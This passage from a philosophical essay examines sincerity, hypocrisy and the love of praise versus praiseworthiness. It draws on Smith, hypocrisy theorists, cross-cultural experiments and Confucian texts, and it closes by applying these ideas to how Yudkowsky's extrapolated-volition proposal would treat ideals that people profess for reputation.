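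This argument leaves out the possibility that a weaker desire can change what someone does. Suppose a woman rates the bother of washing at five, the value of being clean at four, and the value of being thought clean at two. She doesn't wash when she's alone, because four is less than five, but she does when someone is watching, because her reasons then add up to six. Being watched changes what she does even though she cares twice as much about being clean. She would behave the same way if those two values were swapped, so the study doesn't support Smith either.

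People who do the right thing when nobody can see are better evidence for Smith's claim that the love of praiseworthiness is stronger than the love of praise. *Choosing Less over More Money* illustrates the claim with one-player games in which people turn down money with no one watching. But the strength of the two desires probably varies between ideals, since in private people are more reluctant to lie than to withhold money from a stranger.

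Brennan also argues from self-deception. Someone who cares a great deal whether a claim is true will check it carefully, yet people judge themselves generously and seldom check. In a survey at the University of Nebraska, 68% of the teaching staff placed themselves in the top quarter for teaching. Brennan thinks that if they badly wanted to be good teachers, they would have taken more trouble to find out whether they were.

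They might not have. A man who finds a lump may put off seeing a doctor because he cares so much about the answer. Brennan also treats the wish to be worthy of esteem as the same thing as the wish for one's own esteem, but the two differ in self-deceivers, who have their own esteem without deserving it. If a man does a good deed and forgets it by morning, he still deserves praise for it, but it can no longer help him think well of himself. The survey shows how much people want a good opinion of themselves, but little about how much they want that opinion to be accurate.

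Smith is partly to blame for the confusion, since he calls self-approval the main thing a person should care about and says that to love it is to love virtue. That is true only if people know the facts about their own conduct when they judge it. Smith knew that they often avoid those facts, since he wrote a chapter on self-deceit.

Brennan points out that someone who wants to be good, and suspects that she may be doing wrong, has good reason to ask other people what they think. Hiding what she did wouldn't help her find out whether it was wrong. If she invites opinions about her good deeds and conceals the doubtful ones, she probably wants praise more than she wants to deserve it.

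### When the imagined spectator is wrong

A wish to deserve praise is only as good as the standard for deserving it. A young officer in a society that admires duelling, for example, may want to be worthy of his regiment's respect, and would never claim credit for a duel he had not fought. When a stranger insults him on an empty road, where nobody will hear of it, he challenges the man and kills him, because he would be ashamed to walk away. His ideal is terrible, but he holds it sincerely, since he lives by it even when nobody is watching.

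The distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it holds even when the imagined spectator is cruel. Smith's further claim, that the love of praiseworthiness is a love of real virtue, is harder to defend. He could answer that the officer is imagining only his regiment, and that a truly impartial spectator would also consider the duel from the dead man's side. But the officer learned to imagine spectators from the people around him, so if none of them would care about the death, the spectator he imagines may not care either.

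Smith sees part of this problem. He compares the man within, our inner judge, to the demigods of the poets, who are partly immortal and partly human. When everyone condemns an innocent man, his inner judge still acquits him, but "with fear and hesitation". *The Moral Value of Social Shame* (2024) likewise argues that shame has moral value in Smith's theory but that he saw its limits, because spectators misjudge. The crowd shakes the innocent man's confidence but leaves his standard sound, whereas the officer's spectators have shaped the standard by which he judges himself.

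*Adam Smith and the wealth-worshipping spectator* argues that, for Smith, ambitious people who chase riches do want to deserve recognition for excellence. But they live in a society that worships wealth, so they replace the impartial spectator with a wealth-worshipping one and follow his advice. They could be perfectly sincere, and more honesty about their motives would not help them, because they are mistaken about what is excellent.

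Smith's theory does offer one way to correct a bad standard. He describes the love of praiseworthiness as a desire to be what we approve of in other people. The officer may admire a comrade who spared a beaten enemy. If he asks why mercy was admirable on the battlefield but would have been shameful on the road, he may start to change his mind. This can happen only if he already admires something that conflicts with duelling. Most people admire enough different things to make that likely, but someone whose standards were all cruel would have nothing to correct them with.

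### Ideals that begin as a wish for approval

Scholars disagree about whether people are born with the love of praiseworthiness. Ryan Patrick Hanley thinks that, for Smith, it comes before the love of praise. In *Love Redirected*, Sivertsen (2017) argues that this is almost certainly wrong, because people have to care what others think before they learn to look at themselves from outside, and only then can they see that something may win praise without deserving it. Smith also calls the desire to please others "original" but never uses that word for the love of praiseworthiness. Sivertsen concludes that the love of praiseworthiness is the love of praise redirected from other people to the impartial spectator.

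The textual evidence for Sivertsen's account is not conclusive, because Smith says that the love of praiseworthiness does not come entirely from the love of praise. He added most of that chapter in the book's last edition and did not explain how it fits the rest. But the account is plausible as psychology. For example, a child might share her sweets because her father praises her for it. Later she notices that he would praise her just as warmly if she lied about sharing, and that she would not enjoy that praise.

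Mandeville would say that this history reveals underlying self-interest. Brennan came to have a related worry about the theory of social norms he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which based norms on people's interest in esteem. Pettit recalls the worry in the abstract of a memorial lecture, UNC Philosophy's *In Honor of Geoffrey Brennan* (2022). If norms begin in self-interest, perhaps they can only give people self-interested reasons to obey.

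How a desire started does not settle what sustains it now, so the worry does not follow from the history alone. Many people learn the piano to please their parents and still play after their parents have died. Sometimes a desire conflicts with the motive that first produced it, which shows that it no longer depends on that motive. Sivertsen illustrates this with the Lord Chief Justice in Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 2*, who once sent the king's unruly son to prison. When the son becomes king, the judge refuses to flatter him or beg forgiveness, and defends what he did. He may have learned justice by being praised for it, but if he still wanted only praise, he would have apologized.

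Most people never face such a test, and their concern for esteem may stay in the background. Brennan and Pettit (2000) point out in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that in ordinary life, openly trying to look virtuous tends to fail. A pianist who is plainly showing off still proves that she can play, but a man who is kind in order to impress us gives us little reason to think he would be kind otherwise. People may therefore gain the most esteem by making a habit of conduct that others admire and not thinking about the admiration. Brennan and Pettit call this the virtual pursuit of esteem. A public servant might work hard because the work matters, and notice how much she valued appreciation only if it stopped.

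They consider this compatible with genuine virtue, but it depends on what she would do next. If she stopped caring whether the work was done well, her ideal was always about reputation, even if she rarely thought about her reputation. If she became discouraged and did less, but still wished she could do the work properly, her failing would be closer to weakness of will. If she took the silence as a sign that she was doing something wrong and tried to find out what, her concern for esteem would serve her ideal.

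This may be why we see total indifference to other people's opinions as a fault. Brennan and Pettit remark that we would think someone this indifferent shameless, or at least far too sure of himself. Someone who sincerely wants to be fair needs other people to tell him when he isn't, and it would be odd if their criticism never stung.

Their account of why esteem is scarce suggests another difference between the two desires. People give esteem largely by comparing others with what is usual. In a town where few householders clear the litter outside their fences, someone who does stands out. If everyone starts doing it, she earns no special credit, and only those who stop get noticed. So someone who clears litter to win her neighbours' admiration has a reason to be sorry when they join in, whereas someone who wants a clean street, or wants to be the sort of person who helps keep it clean, should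 be delighted.

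## Whether hypocrisy does some good

People who only pretend to care about a standard may still do some good, just as a householder who clears litter only to impress her neighbours leaves the street cleaner. The Duc de La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French nobleman who wrote cynical maxims about human motives, went further in the best-known remark about hypocrisy, calling it a homage that vice pays to virtue.

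### What a pretence presupposes

The maxim implies that people fake a virtue only where someone recognises it as one. Similarly, forgers copy only banknotes that shops still accept. A dishonest man gains nothing by pretending to be honest unless somebody around him respects honesty. Among thieves who despise it, he would do better to pretend to be more ruthless than he is.

La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy the homage vice pays to virtue, but the hypocrite need not value virtue himself. The quotation site WIST lists a 1694 English translation that uses "homage" and a 1917 one that uses "tribute". Both words leave the hypocrite's own view open, since a vassal may kneel out of love for his lord or fear of his lord's soldiers.

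The standard a hypocrite pretends to meet need not be good. In a regiment that admires duelling, a gentle officer may pretend to be eager for duels. He is hiding a decent trait and faking a bad one, and his pretence shows only what he thinks his comrades admire.

### Why politics may need pretence

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar considers cruelty the worst vice, as Times Higher Education explains, and thinks that people who hate hypocrisy more than cruelty do harm. She writes, in a passage quoted in Tillyris's *The Virtue of Vice* (2015), that hypocrisy remains "the only unforgivable sin", even among people who can explain away almost every other vice. Suppose one prison governor beats inmates and boasts about it, while another beats a few in secret and professes to be humane. Someone who hates hypocrisy most will prefer the first governor, although more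 people suffer under him. The second has to keep the beatings rare enough to hide, so his pretence protects some inmates.

Shklar also thinks that democracy encourages both hypocrisy and accusations of it. In her explanation, quoted in Peter Berkowitz's *The Politic Moralist* (1997), politicians have to persuade people, which takes some dissembling, and they compete for office, which gives each party a reason to accuse the others of it. Nyhan's *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (2005) applies her chapter to the Schiavo case, an American dispute over whether doctors should stop feeding a severely brain-damaged woman. Both sides accused each other of hypocrisy. People who disagree deeply are drawn to such charges because it is easier to show that an opponent has been inconsistent than that he is wrong. But even if every charge had been true, voters would have learned nothing from them about when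 doctors should let a patient die.

She argues that pretence helps unequal people treat one another as equals. A manager who privately thinks women less able may still hire a woman and treat her with respect, because he knows his colleagues would object if he didn't. The woman is better off than she would be under a manager who openly acted on the same prejudice. But she benefits only where other people can see what he does, and he may still mark her down in a confidential reference.

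Ruth Grant's defence of hypocrisy in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997) concerns people who hold power. She defines a hypocrite as someone who pretends to be morally better than he is for his own advantage. According to Berkowitz, her argument starts from Machiavelli's view that politicians depend on people whose interests conflict with their own, so they can't rely on trust as friends do or use force as open enemies do. For example, two party leaders who despise each other may need each other's votes to pass a budget. They may pass it if each praises the other's concern for the country, but they probably won't if both say what they think.

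Tillyris thinks Grant understates the problem, because politicians also disagree about what is good. Even two leaders with no selfish aims might find each other's ideals repugnant, and they would still have to cooperate.

Grant doesn't excuse every deception. Drawing on Rousseau, she describes a person of integrity who never deceives himself and deceives others only for the sake of justice. Such a person may also accept less than justice demands for the time being. Rousseau, for example, advised the Poles to reform serfdom gradually, although his principles condemned it. But almost any politician can deceive himself into believing that his deceptions serve justice.

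Her argument is also stronger for pretence between politicians than for pretence towards voters. The two party leaders probably aren't fooled by each other's compliments, but politicians often do fool voters. Tillyris sets out three reasons critics object to this in a democracy: citizens need accurate information to control their government, the government holds its power in trust for them, and they cannot choose well between candidates who misrepresent themselves. He thinks these critics expect too much of politics, but a budget deal doesn't excuse politicians for misleading the public about what is in the budget.

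David Runciman distinguishes personal hypocrisy from political hypocrisy, which voters tend to confuse. As the RSA's *Do as I say, not as I do* (2008) describes his view, personal hypocrisy is a mismatch between a politician's private behaviour and the ideals he advocates. His example is Eliot Spitzer, the New York governor who had prosecuted prostitution rings and resigned after newspapers revealed that he paid for sex. Political hypocrisy means concealing the realities of a policy to deceive the public. It usually affects many more people than personal hypocrisy does, even though it is less interesting to gossip about.

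Runciman also distinguishes hypocrites who know what they are doing from those who hide it even from themselves. Prospect's *To thine own self be true* calls these first-order and second-order hypocrisy. According to the publisher's summary of Runciman's *Political Hypocrisy* (2010), the most dangerous kind of hypocrisy is claiming to have a politics without it. A politician who knows he is pretending can at least notice when the pretence has gone too far, but one who believes in his own purity has no reason to check.

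### Speaking for the public interest

In the defences so far, hypocrisy keeps the peace. Jon Elster thinks it can also make decisions fairer. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) contrasts a view of politics centred on private votes that express private interests with one centred on public debate. A voter can choose whatever benefits him without explaining himself, but a speaker who says "vote for this because it will make me rich" will persuade nobody, so he has to claim that his proposal serves everyone.

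Suppose a wheat farmer wants a subsidy for wheat. In the assembly, he argues that the state should support farms in a drought. Drought also hurts sheep farmers, so he includes them, because leaving them out would expose his self-interest. The following year the drought misses his district, and he must either vote to help other people or abandon the principle he defended in public. He is still selfish, but the result is fairer than the wheat subsidy he first wanted. Elster named this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in a passage that Martí Mármol quotes at the start of *Democracia y deliberación*. In that passage, Elster calls the effects wholly beneficial.

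A clever speaker can find a public-spirited argument for nearly anything, and Berkowitz warns that a politics built on talk favours the well educated and well connected. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, argues that self-interest has a legitimate place in public discussion. Making everyone sound impartial can hide the interests that a fair settlement has to weigh. For example, if a factory's night cleaners are allowed to speak only of the common good, they may never get to say that the last bus leaves before their shift ends.

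Elster's farmer behaves better only because others can hold him to his words. Some philosophers hoped that pretence would also change the people who practise it. Kant dismissed good manners as an illusion of virtue. But Berkowitz points out that Kant also said they promote a feeling for virtue itself, because people try to bring the illusion closer to the truth.

### Whether conduct follows the profession

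If Kant was right, people who take a public stand for the sake of their reputation should keep to it even after it stops helping their reputation. Michael Pallak and colleagues ran something close to a test of this in the 1970s, which Robert Cialdini describes in his book *Influence*. Simply asking homeowners in Iowa to save natural gas had no clear effect. The researchers then told another group that newspapers would name those who agreed as public-spirited citizens, and these households used 12.2% less gas in the first month. Later the researchers wrote to say that the names would not appear, and the households used 15.5% less over the rest of the winter.

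People who were saving gas only to see their names in the paper should have turned the heating up again once that reward was withdrawn. They may have kept saving because they had come to think of themselves as people who save energy, and now had no other explanation for doing it. Or they may have grown used to a cooler house, or already have sealed the windows. This is also a single old study, and the sacrifice was easy. But the result fits the research on induced hypocrisy, in which people who had spoken up for a standard sometimes moved closer to it when reminded of their lapses.

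Governments have less to lose by making promises they don't intend to keep. Oona Hathaway (2002) compared the human rights records of 166 countries and found that countries that had ratified treaties did not reliably have better records than those that hadn't, and sometimes had worse ones. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) also found that ratification alone often made no difference, but governments behaved better where citizens had strong links to international campaigning groups. Beth Simmons (2009) found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people there had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them.

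These studies compare countries that chose to sign with countries that didn't, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it. Their results fit Elster's view that an insincere profession is useful mainly when somebody else can use it. Times and Seasons' *the theology of jeffersonian hypocrisy* (2005) cites the American Declaration of Independence as an example of the virtues of hypocrisy. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned slaves. Opponents of slavery later quoted his words against it, and in 1963 Martin Luther King called the declaration a promissory note on which America had defaulted. But slaveholders were able to ignore the declaration for almost ninety years, and the blog notes that Britain, which had made no such declaration, outlawed slavery long before the United States did.

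### What hypocrisy costs

In *On Revolution*, Hannah Arendt responds to La Rochefoucauld by asking why people should hate hypocrisy so much if it compliments virtue and shames people into hiding their other vices. Her explanation begins with Socrates, who believed that nobody can do wrong entirely unseen, because the person who acts also witnesses the act. A thief whom nobody suspects still knows that he is a thief. The hypocrite wants to convince himself as well as other people, so he corrupts this witness and, in Arendt's phrase, "bears false witness against himself". She concludes that integrity can survive underneath every vice except hypocrisy.

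Arendt's objection applies to Runciman's second-order hypocrites and mostly not to the first-order ones. She says that Machiavelli's prince, who displays virtues he knows he lacks, is not a hypocrite. She and Grant therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Grant's person of integrity may deceive others but never himself. By Arendt's standard, most of the people who overrode Batson's coin flip were not thoroughly corrupt either, since their modest ratings of themselves suggest that they were still honest with themselves.

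Arendt is just as worried about people who hunt hypocrites. During the French Revolution, Robespierre treated patriotism as a matter of the heart, which nobody can inspect, so he could never tell true patriots from false ones and the search for traitors had no natural end. She thinks he distrusted others partly because he could not be sure of himself. Motives are obscure even to the people who have them, and when everyone has to display pure ones, everyone becomes a hypocrite. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Hypocrisy and Fascism* (2018) adds her point that a citizen's legal rights are also a kind of mask, and that people lost its protection when the revolutionaries tore it off along with the masks of hypocrites.

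The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrisy is wrong because of what hypocrites do to others. The Prindle Institute introduces his view with the example of a person who scolds others for eating animals while ordering a hamburger. If eating meat is wrong, she does wrong by eating it, but that doesn't explain why her hypocrisy is wrong. On Wallace's account, blame exposes people to disapproval that everyone has an interest in avoiding. By blaming others but not herself, she treats her interests as more important than theirs, and so denies that they are her equals.

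Philosophers still dispute this. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends it against recent critics. Isserow and Klein propose instead that hypocrites undermine their own claim to moral authority, and Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, finds serious objections to all the usual explanations. Even if Wallace is right, his argument applies only to people who blame others, and not to the man who says "I wish I gave more" and criticises nobody. The woman's hypocrisy also doesn't make her wrong about animals.

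When people learn that someone who preached a standard was ignoring it, they may decide that nobody believes in it. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven his family from London to Durham during a lockdown his government had imposed. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright reported in *The Lancet* that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England. They saw no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. This shows that exposure can discredit the people who set a rule, but not that the public stopped believing in the rule. Many people were angry because they had kept it themselves.

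### Two readings of the homage

La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy the homage vice pays to virtue. A hypocrite may offer that homage for either of two reasons, which have very different implications for whether he holds the ideals he professes. One is that he privately accepts the standard he pretends to meet. First Things' *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?* describes such a hypocrite as speaking the truth about right and wrong because he knows it, even though he doesn't live by it. A father who hides his drinking and urges his children never to start may be like this. If so, what he professes is good evidence of what he values.

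Or the hypocrite may know only that other people accept the standard. Molière's Tartuffe pretends to be devout to get his host Orgon's money. When Orgon's son denounces him, as Tillyris recounts, Tartuffe agrees that he is wicked, and Orgon is so impressed by his humility that he offers him his fortune. The confession is true, but it is also part of the act. We can learn a great deal from this show of piety about what Orgon admires, but nothing about how Tartuffe behaves.

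The maxim's argument supports only the second reading. A pretence requires an audience that respects the standard, but it works equally well whether or not the pretender respects it too. Showing that he does requires other evidence, such as the low marks that the coin cheats gave themselves.

A person can also accept a standard without wanting to live by it. A burglar who locks his own front door sincerely wants people to respect property, but would like to be the exception. Similarly, Wallace's hypocrite may sincerely believe that people should not eat animals, and may be pleased whenever someone else gives up meat. But if she has no wish to give it up herself, she doesn't hold that belief as an ideal for her own life.

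On the second reading, the ideals people profess are at best evidence of what their society praises, and people can be wrong even about that. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the great majority of young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and those men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Before learning it, a man who tried to keep his neighbours' respect by speaking against women working could have been deferring to a standard that few of them held.

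## How cultures differ in judging the gap between word and deed

Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hypocrisy and culture* that people in some societies are less inclined to take a speaker's words as a claim about herself. Listeners who don't take her words that way won't feel fooled when she acts differently. So even if people condemn hypocrites for sending false signals about their character, and everyone has reason to avoid being fooled, hypocrites may be less unpopular in those societies.

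Effron and colleagues base their argument on two models of the self. People in North America and Western Europe tend towards the independent model, in which a person has a true character that stays the same whoever is present. People in much of Asia and Latin America tend towards the interdependent model, which gives more weight to roles and relationships, and these call for different behaviour in different company. Effron and colleagues add that every society has some of both.

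Suppose an employee urges her colleagues to follow safety rules that she ignores herself. Someone who looks for her true character may see a careless person pretending to be careful, while someone who focuses on her role may see an employee helping her boss or sparing her colleagues a penalty. In the second view, she never claimed to be careful, so she has not deceived anyone.

### The campaigner who was speeding

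In the first of four studies, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read online about a man who drove far over the speed limit on holiday, a journalist who copied two sentences from a book, and a teacher who used cocaine abroad. They rated how bad each person was and how harshly each should be punished. Then they learned that each person had preached against the same offence at work, and rated them again.

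| Average rating | Before learning of the preaching | After |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation by Americans (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Condemnation by Indians (1–6) | 4.69 | 4.31 |
| Punishment chosen by Americans (1–7) | 3.81 | 4.51 |
| Punishment chosen by Indians (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.57 |

Americans judged offenders more harshly after learning that they had preached against the offense. Indians thought slightly better of them, perhaps giving them credit for doing their duty, and left the punishment unchanged. Indians had been harsher than Americans before learning of the preaching, so they were not simply more tolerant of speeding or plagiarism.

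All three offenders had preached as part of their jobs. For example, the driver's boss had asked him to work on a road-safety campaign, and the state curriculum required the teacher to warn pupils about drugs. It was therefore easy to see the preaching as a duty, yet Americans still held it against the offenders.

In the second study, 192 Americans and 186 Indians read only the speeding story and, before giving their final ratings, said why they thought the man had led the campaign. On a scale from −3 (generous) to +3 (selfish), Americans averaged 0.78 and Indians 0.39. Participants who thought his reasons more selfish also condemned him more. Being American was associated with 0.16 points more condemnation through this difference in perceived selfishness (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.28).

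This is the only direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, and it is weak. Learning about the campaign did not make Americans reliably harsher than Indians in this study, so there was little difference for the explanations to account for. Effron and colleagues suggest that asking about the man's reasons made people consider explanations they would normally have overlooked, and they do find the difference when they pool the two studies. But they did not vary his reasons, so some participants may have called him selfish because they already disliked him. In the first study, participants' scores on a questionnaire about how interdependently they saw themselves did not explain the difference between the countries, though Effron and colleagues consider such questionnaires unreliable.

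### Students and managers

The third study included 357 students in the United States, Japan and Indonesia. Each read about an employee who broke either a smoking law or a speed limit on holiday. In one version he had campaigned against the same offence, in another against the other offence, and in a third he had done publicity work without preaching. The researchers standardized the ratings within each country, so the table shows how each country's students responded to the three versions but not which country was harshest overall.

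| Average condemnation | No preaching | Preached against the other offence | Preached against the same offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.57 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Japan | −0.43 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.22 |

Effron and colleagues compared the last column with the average of the other two. On this measure, students in all three countries condemned the man more for breaking the rule he had preached. The effect was 1.36 standard deviations in the United States, 0.83 in Japan and 0.61 in Indonesia, and the American effect was significantly larger than either of the others.

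However, this comparison also reflects dislike of people who preach. In both preaching versions, the man reprimanded people for minor lapses, which could make him unpopular whatever he did on holiday. American and Japanese students condemned him much more than the publicist even when he had preached about something else. The last two columns isolate the contradiction better, because the man preaches in both. The increase between them is 0.44 in the United States, 0.31 in Indonesia and 0.17 in Japan. The differences between countries are in the predicted direction but, judging by the published confidence intervals, could be due to chance.

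In the fourth study, 228 business students from 46 countries rated their most recent manager. Effron and colleagues scored the country where each student had lived longest on a standard index of national individualism. Students trusted managers more when their words matched their deeds, especially if the students came from more individualist countries. Each one-point increase in how well words matched deeds was associated with 0.54 points more trust at the individualist end of the index, represented by the United States, and 0.19 points more at the other end, represented by Venezuela. The lower figure is a projection from the overall trend, because only one student was Venezuelan and 13 other countries also contributed one student each.

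Nobody appears to have published a large direct replication of these studies. The closest follow-up may be a 2022 comparison of Americans and Chinese by Song Wu and the researchers who ran the online coin experiments, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange. Americans judged people who broke the rules they preached more harshly if those people had high status, but Chinese participants did not. This fits the idea that Americans are quicker to see self-interest behind preaching, although the finding is more about who is preaching than about the gap between word and deed.

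The studies support a difference in how strongly cultures disapprove of hypocrisy. Japanese and Indonesian students also thought worse of the man who broke his own rule, and none of the studies suggests that any society is indifferent to whether people practise what they preach.

### Good deeds in Thailand

Culture might also affect how people behave after they have shown themselves to be good. In *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) sorted licensing experiments by region and found an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations in North America and 0.24 in Western Europe. In South-East Asia the effect was −0.37, meaning that people behaved better after a good deed.

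The South-East Asian figure comes from one unpublished study that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch ran themselves, with 111 people in Thailand. They counted its five outcomes as five results. When Kuper and Bott merged these into one, the confidence interval extended from −0.75 to just above zero. The difference from North America remained significant, but the difference from Europe did not.

The result also contradicts the theory behind the analysis, which predicted more licensing where morality is more central to people's identity. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch gauged this centrality from survey answers about religion and unselfishness. About 57% of Thais said religion was important in their lives, compared with 40% of Americans and 13% of Germans, so Thais should have shown the most licensing. They showed the least. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch suggested that South-East Asians are less influenced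 by what they have just done, but they had no data to test this.

Many more studies of moral licensing come from North America and Europe than from elsewhere, yet even the direction of the difference between these two regions depends on how one corrects for publication bias. One of Kuper and Bott's methods gives an effect size of 0.31 for North America and 0.11 for Europe, while the other gives −0.13 and 0.10. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* found no significant difference between the two regions. It also warns that studies from one culture often come from the same laboratories and use similar methods, so a difference in procedure can easily look like a difference in culture. For now, we can learn almost nothing from licensing research about whether people in different cultures hold their ideals more or less sincerely.

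### Honne and tatemae

Japanese has everyday words for a person's private feelings or wishes (honne) and the position they take in front of others (tatemae). If a guest praises a soup she dislikes, and her host knows that guests always praise the soup, her praise is tatemae and deceives nobody.

The psychiatrist Takeo Doi discussed these words in *The Anatomy of the Self* (1986), together with a related pair, omote (the front a person shows) and ura (the back). He described tatemae as conventions that a group agrees to keep up while its members privately have their own motives and opinions. Effron and colleagues draw on this work when they say that both the front and back selves count as authentic, and that knowing when to restrain the back self is a valued skill. A person who defends a tatemae she privately dislikes may be keeping an agreement with the people around her.

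Concluding that the Japanese say one thing and mean another would be a mistake. English speakers also say things they don't mean, such as "we must have lunch" to people they hope to avoid. In *Images of Japanese Society* (1986), Ross Mouer and Yoshio Sugimoto criticised writers on Japanese national character for relying on anecdotes and supposedly unique words, and for neglecting differences within Japan. Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka (1999) reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States and found that 14 did not support the common view that the Japanese are more collectivist. The exception was Geert Hofstede's survey, which is also the source of the individualism scores in the study of managers.

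Tatemae can also serve as an excuse for a broken promise. In 1969 President Nixon believed that the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had promised to limit textile exports, and he was furious when no limits followed. According to a popular story, Sato had only used a polite phrase that any Japanese listener would have understood as a refusal. But Sato's secret envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, later wrote that the prime minister really had agreed to a deal.

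### The thief of virtue

Early Confucians cared a great deal about roles and ritual, but they still objected to people who kept up appearances. In the *Analects* (17.13), Confucius calls the "village worthy" a thief of virtue. He does not explain the remark there, but the philosopher Mencius, who lived more than a century later, does (*Mencius* 7B37).

Mencius describes the "village worthy" as a man who follows the customs of his time and whom the whole village likes. He seems loyal and honest, and critics can find no specific fault in him. He believes he is right, but nobody could follow the way of the ancient sage kings in his company, because he wants only what his neighbours approve of. Mencius reports that Confucius hated such people as he hated weeds that could be mistaken for young grain.

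As far as anyone can see, the village worthy's deeds match his words. His ideals serve his reputation, and because he thinks well of himself, he has probably deceived himself about them too. In the same passage, Mencius describes ambitious people who constantly talk about the ancients but don't live up to their talk. Confucius was willing to teach them if he could find no one better. He therefore ranked people who fell short of a high ideal above a man whose only ideal was his neighbours' approval. Someone who judged sincerity only by whether deeds match words would reverse that ranking.

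In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a gentleman is ashamed when his words go beyond his deeds. After finding a pupil asleep in the daytime, he says that he used to trust people to do what they said, but now he listens to their words and watches what they do. The *Great Learning*, another early Confucian text, tells readers to watch themselves when they are alone, which comes close to a test of whether they would keep their ideals if nobody knew.

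These texts show what some philosophers thought. Ordinary villagers may have disagreed, since they evidently admired the man Confucius despised. But the texts are enough to refute the idea that only Westerners worry about sham virtue, or that people who value proper forms never ask what lies behind them.

### A report or a courtesy

The studies of preaching measured how observers judge a gap between word and deed. If Indians are more forgiving of this gap than Americans, that may be because they are less inclined to assume that a speaker was describing herself. It would not show that they hold fewer sincere ideals.

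Suppose two women in different towns each tell a visitor, "I should do more for my parents." In the first town, people say this only when they mean it. In the second, everyone says it whenever parents come up, just as people elsewhere say "I'm sorry for your loss" whether or not they feel sorrow. The visitor can infer that the first woman wants to do more, but can't tell whether the second does, because she was being polite.

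If three in ten women in each town really want to do more for their parents, a visitor who believes everything he hears will count three in ten in the first town and everyone in the second. A more suspicious visitor might discount the words of any woman who does little for her parents. He would then treat women in the second town as pretenders when they had only followed a convention, including some who sincerely want to do more but lack the time or willpower. Talking to more women would not help either visitor, because the mistake affects everyone who follows the convention.

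A visitor could not tell whether people mean what they say by having one rule for Japan and another for America, because conventions vary within a country. Americans at a funeral or a job interview also say what the occasion requires. To interpret a particular sentence, the visitor would need to know what people in that setting say when they do not have the wish it expresses. Reactions to mismatches between words and deeds vary too. Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) point out in *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* that a mismatch in an organization does not always bring severe consequences and sometimes brings good ones.

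## What extrapolation would do to an ideal held for reputation

A visitor who hears "I should do more for my parents" can only guess whether the speaker means it. Yudkowsky's AI would have much better evidence, because it would model people's minds. It would still have to decide what to do with an ideal that someone professes but does not want to live by, and different parts of his proposal imply different answers.

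Suppose Clara lives in a town where people admire plain living. She often says she wishes she could give up wine, good clothes and holidays abroad. If nobody would ever know how she lived, she would keep all three without regret, so she holds the ideal for the sake of her reputation.

### One ideal, clause by clause

If Clara knew more, she might learn why she talks as she does. Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with a fact about the world, which box holds the diamond, while Arbital lists self-knowledge as a separate improvement. With enough self-knowledge, Clara would notice that she talks about plain living to her neighbours but hardly thinks about it when alone. That would change her ideal only if she objected to her motive. The person who wants green shoes outlawed gives up the idea after discovering that it comes from bitterness, presumably because bitterness seems a bad reason. Clara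 may see nothing wrong with wanting her neighbours to like her, and carry on as before.

Self-knowledge also can't reveal a motive that isn't in Clara's mind. In *Hidden Motives*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson says that *The Elephant in the Brain* is about distal motives, those far from the behaviour, which genetic or cultural evolution would have shaped. Plain living may have spread through Clara's town because it once won people allies. That history would not make anyone's wish to live plainly insincere, so the AI should not discount the wish because of it.

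Thinking faster could help Clara, because with an extra year to think she might notice that she has never turned down a holiday. But Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter, including giving a person's existing mental processes more computing power. That could hurt Clara if one of those processes is making excuses, because she would get better at it.

The clause about the people we wished we were carries the greatest risk. If the AI takes Clara at her word about who she wishes she were, it will model a Clara who cares less about comfort, just as it models a Fred with less hatred. That Clara will look back on the wine and the holidays with distaste. Her distaste doesn't show that the AI understood the real Clara, because the AI produced it by changing her. Fred's horror at his earlier self is better evidence only if the real Fred already wanted to be rid of his hatred.

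If the AI instead looks for the wish in Clara's mind, it will find that she mainly wishes she were someone her neighbours admire. It could help her become that person without taking away her wine, for example by helping her do something else they respect.

Under the condition "had grown up farther together", the AI models people maturing among others and not, in Yudkowsky's phrase, alone "in a padded cell". Clara would spend decades more in front of the audience that produced her ideal. She might come to love plain living for its own sake, as the child who first shares her sweets for praise might come to love sharing. Or she and her neighbours might compete to live the most plainly, as Tosi and Warmke fear people do when they grandstand.

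Yudkowsky allows that the AI might decide some social influences are not worth extrapolating, and says it need not seek out the most appealing trash-talk television. A contest in self-denial looks much more respectable, so people who admire self-denial are less likely to want such contests left out of the extrapolation.

Finally, Yudkowsky wants volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means counting only the desires a person would want counted. This lets Fred leave out his hatred, and it could also let Clara leave out her love of comfort, which embarrasses her but does no harm. People who are used to presenting a flattering version of themselves may edit their desires in the same way, and they wouldn't always be better off without the unflattering ones.

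### Which question comes first

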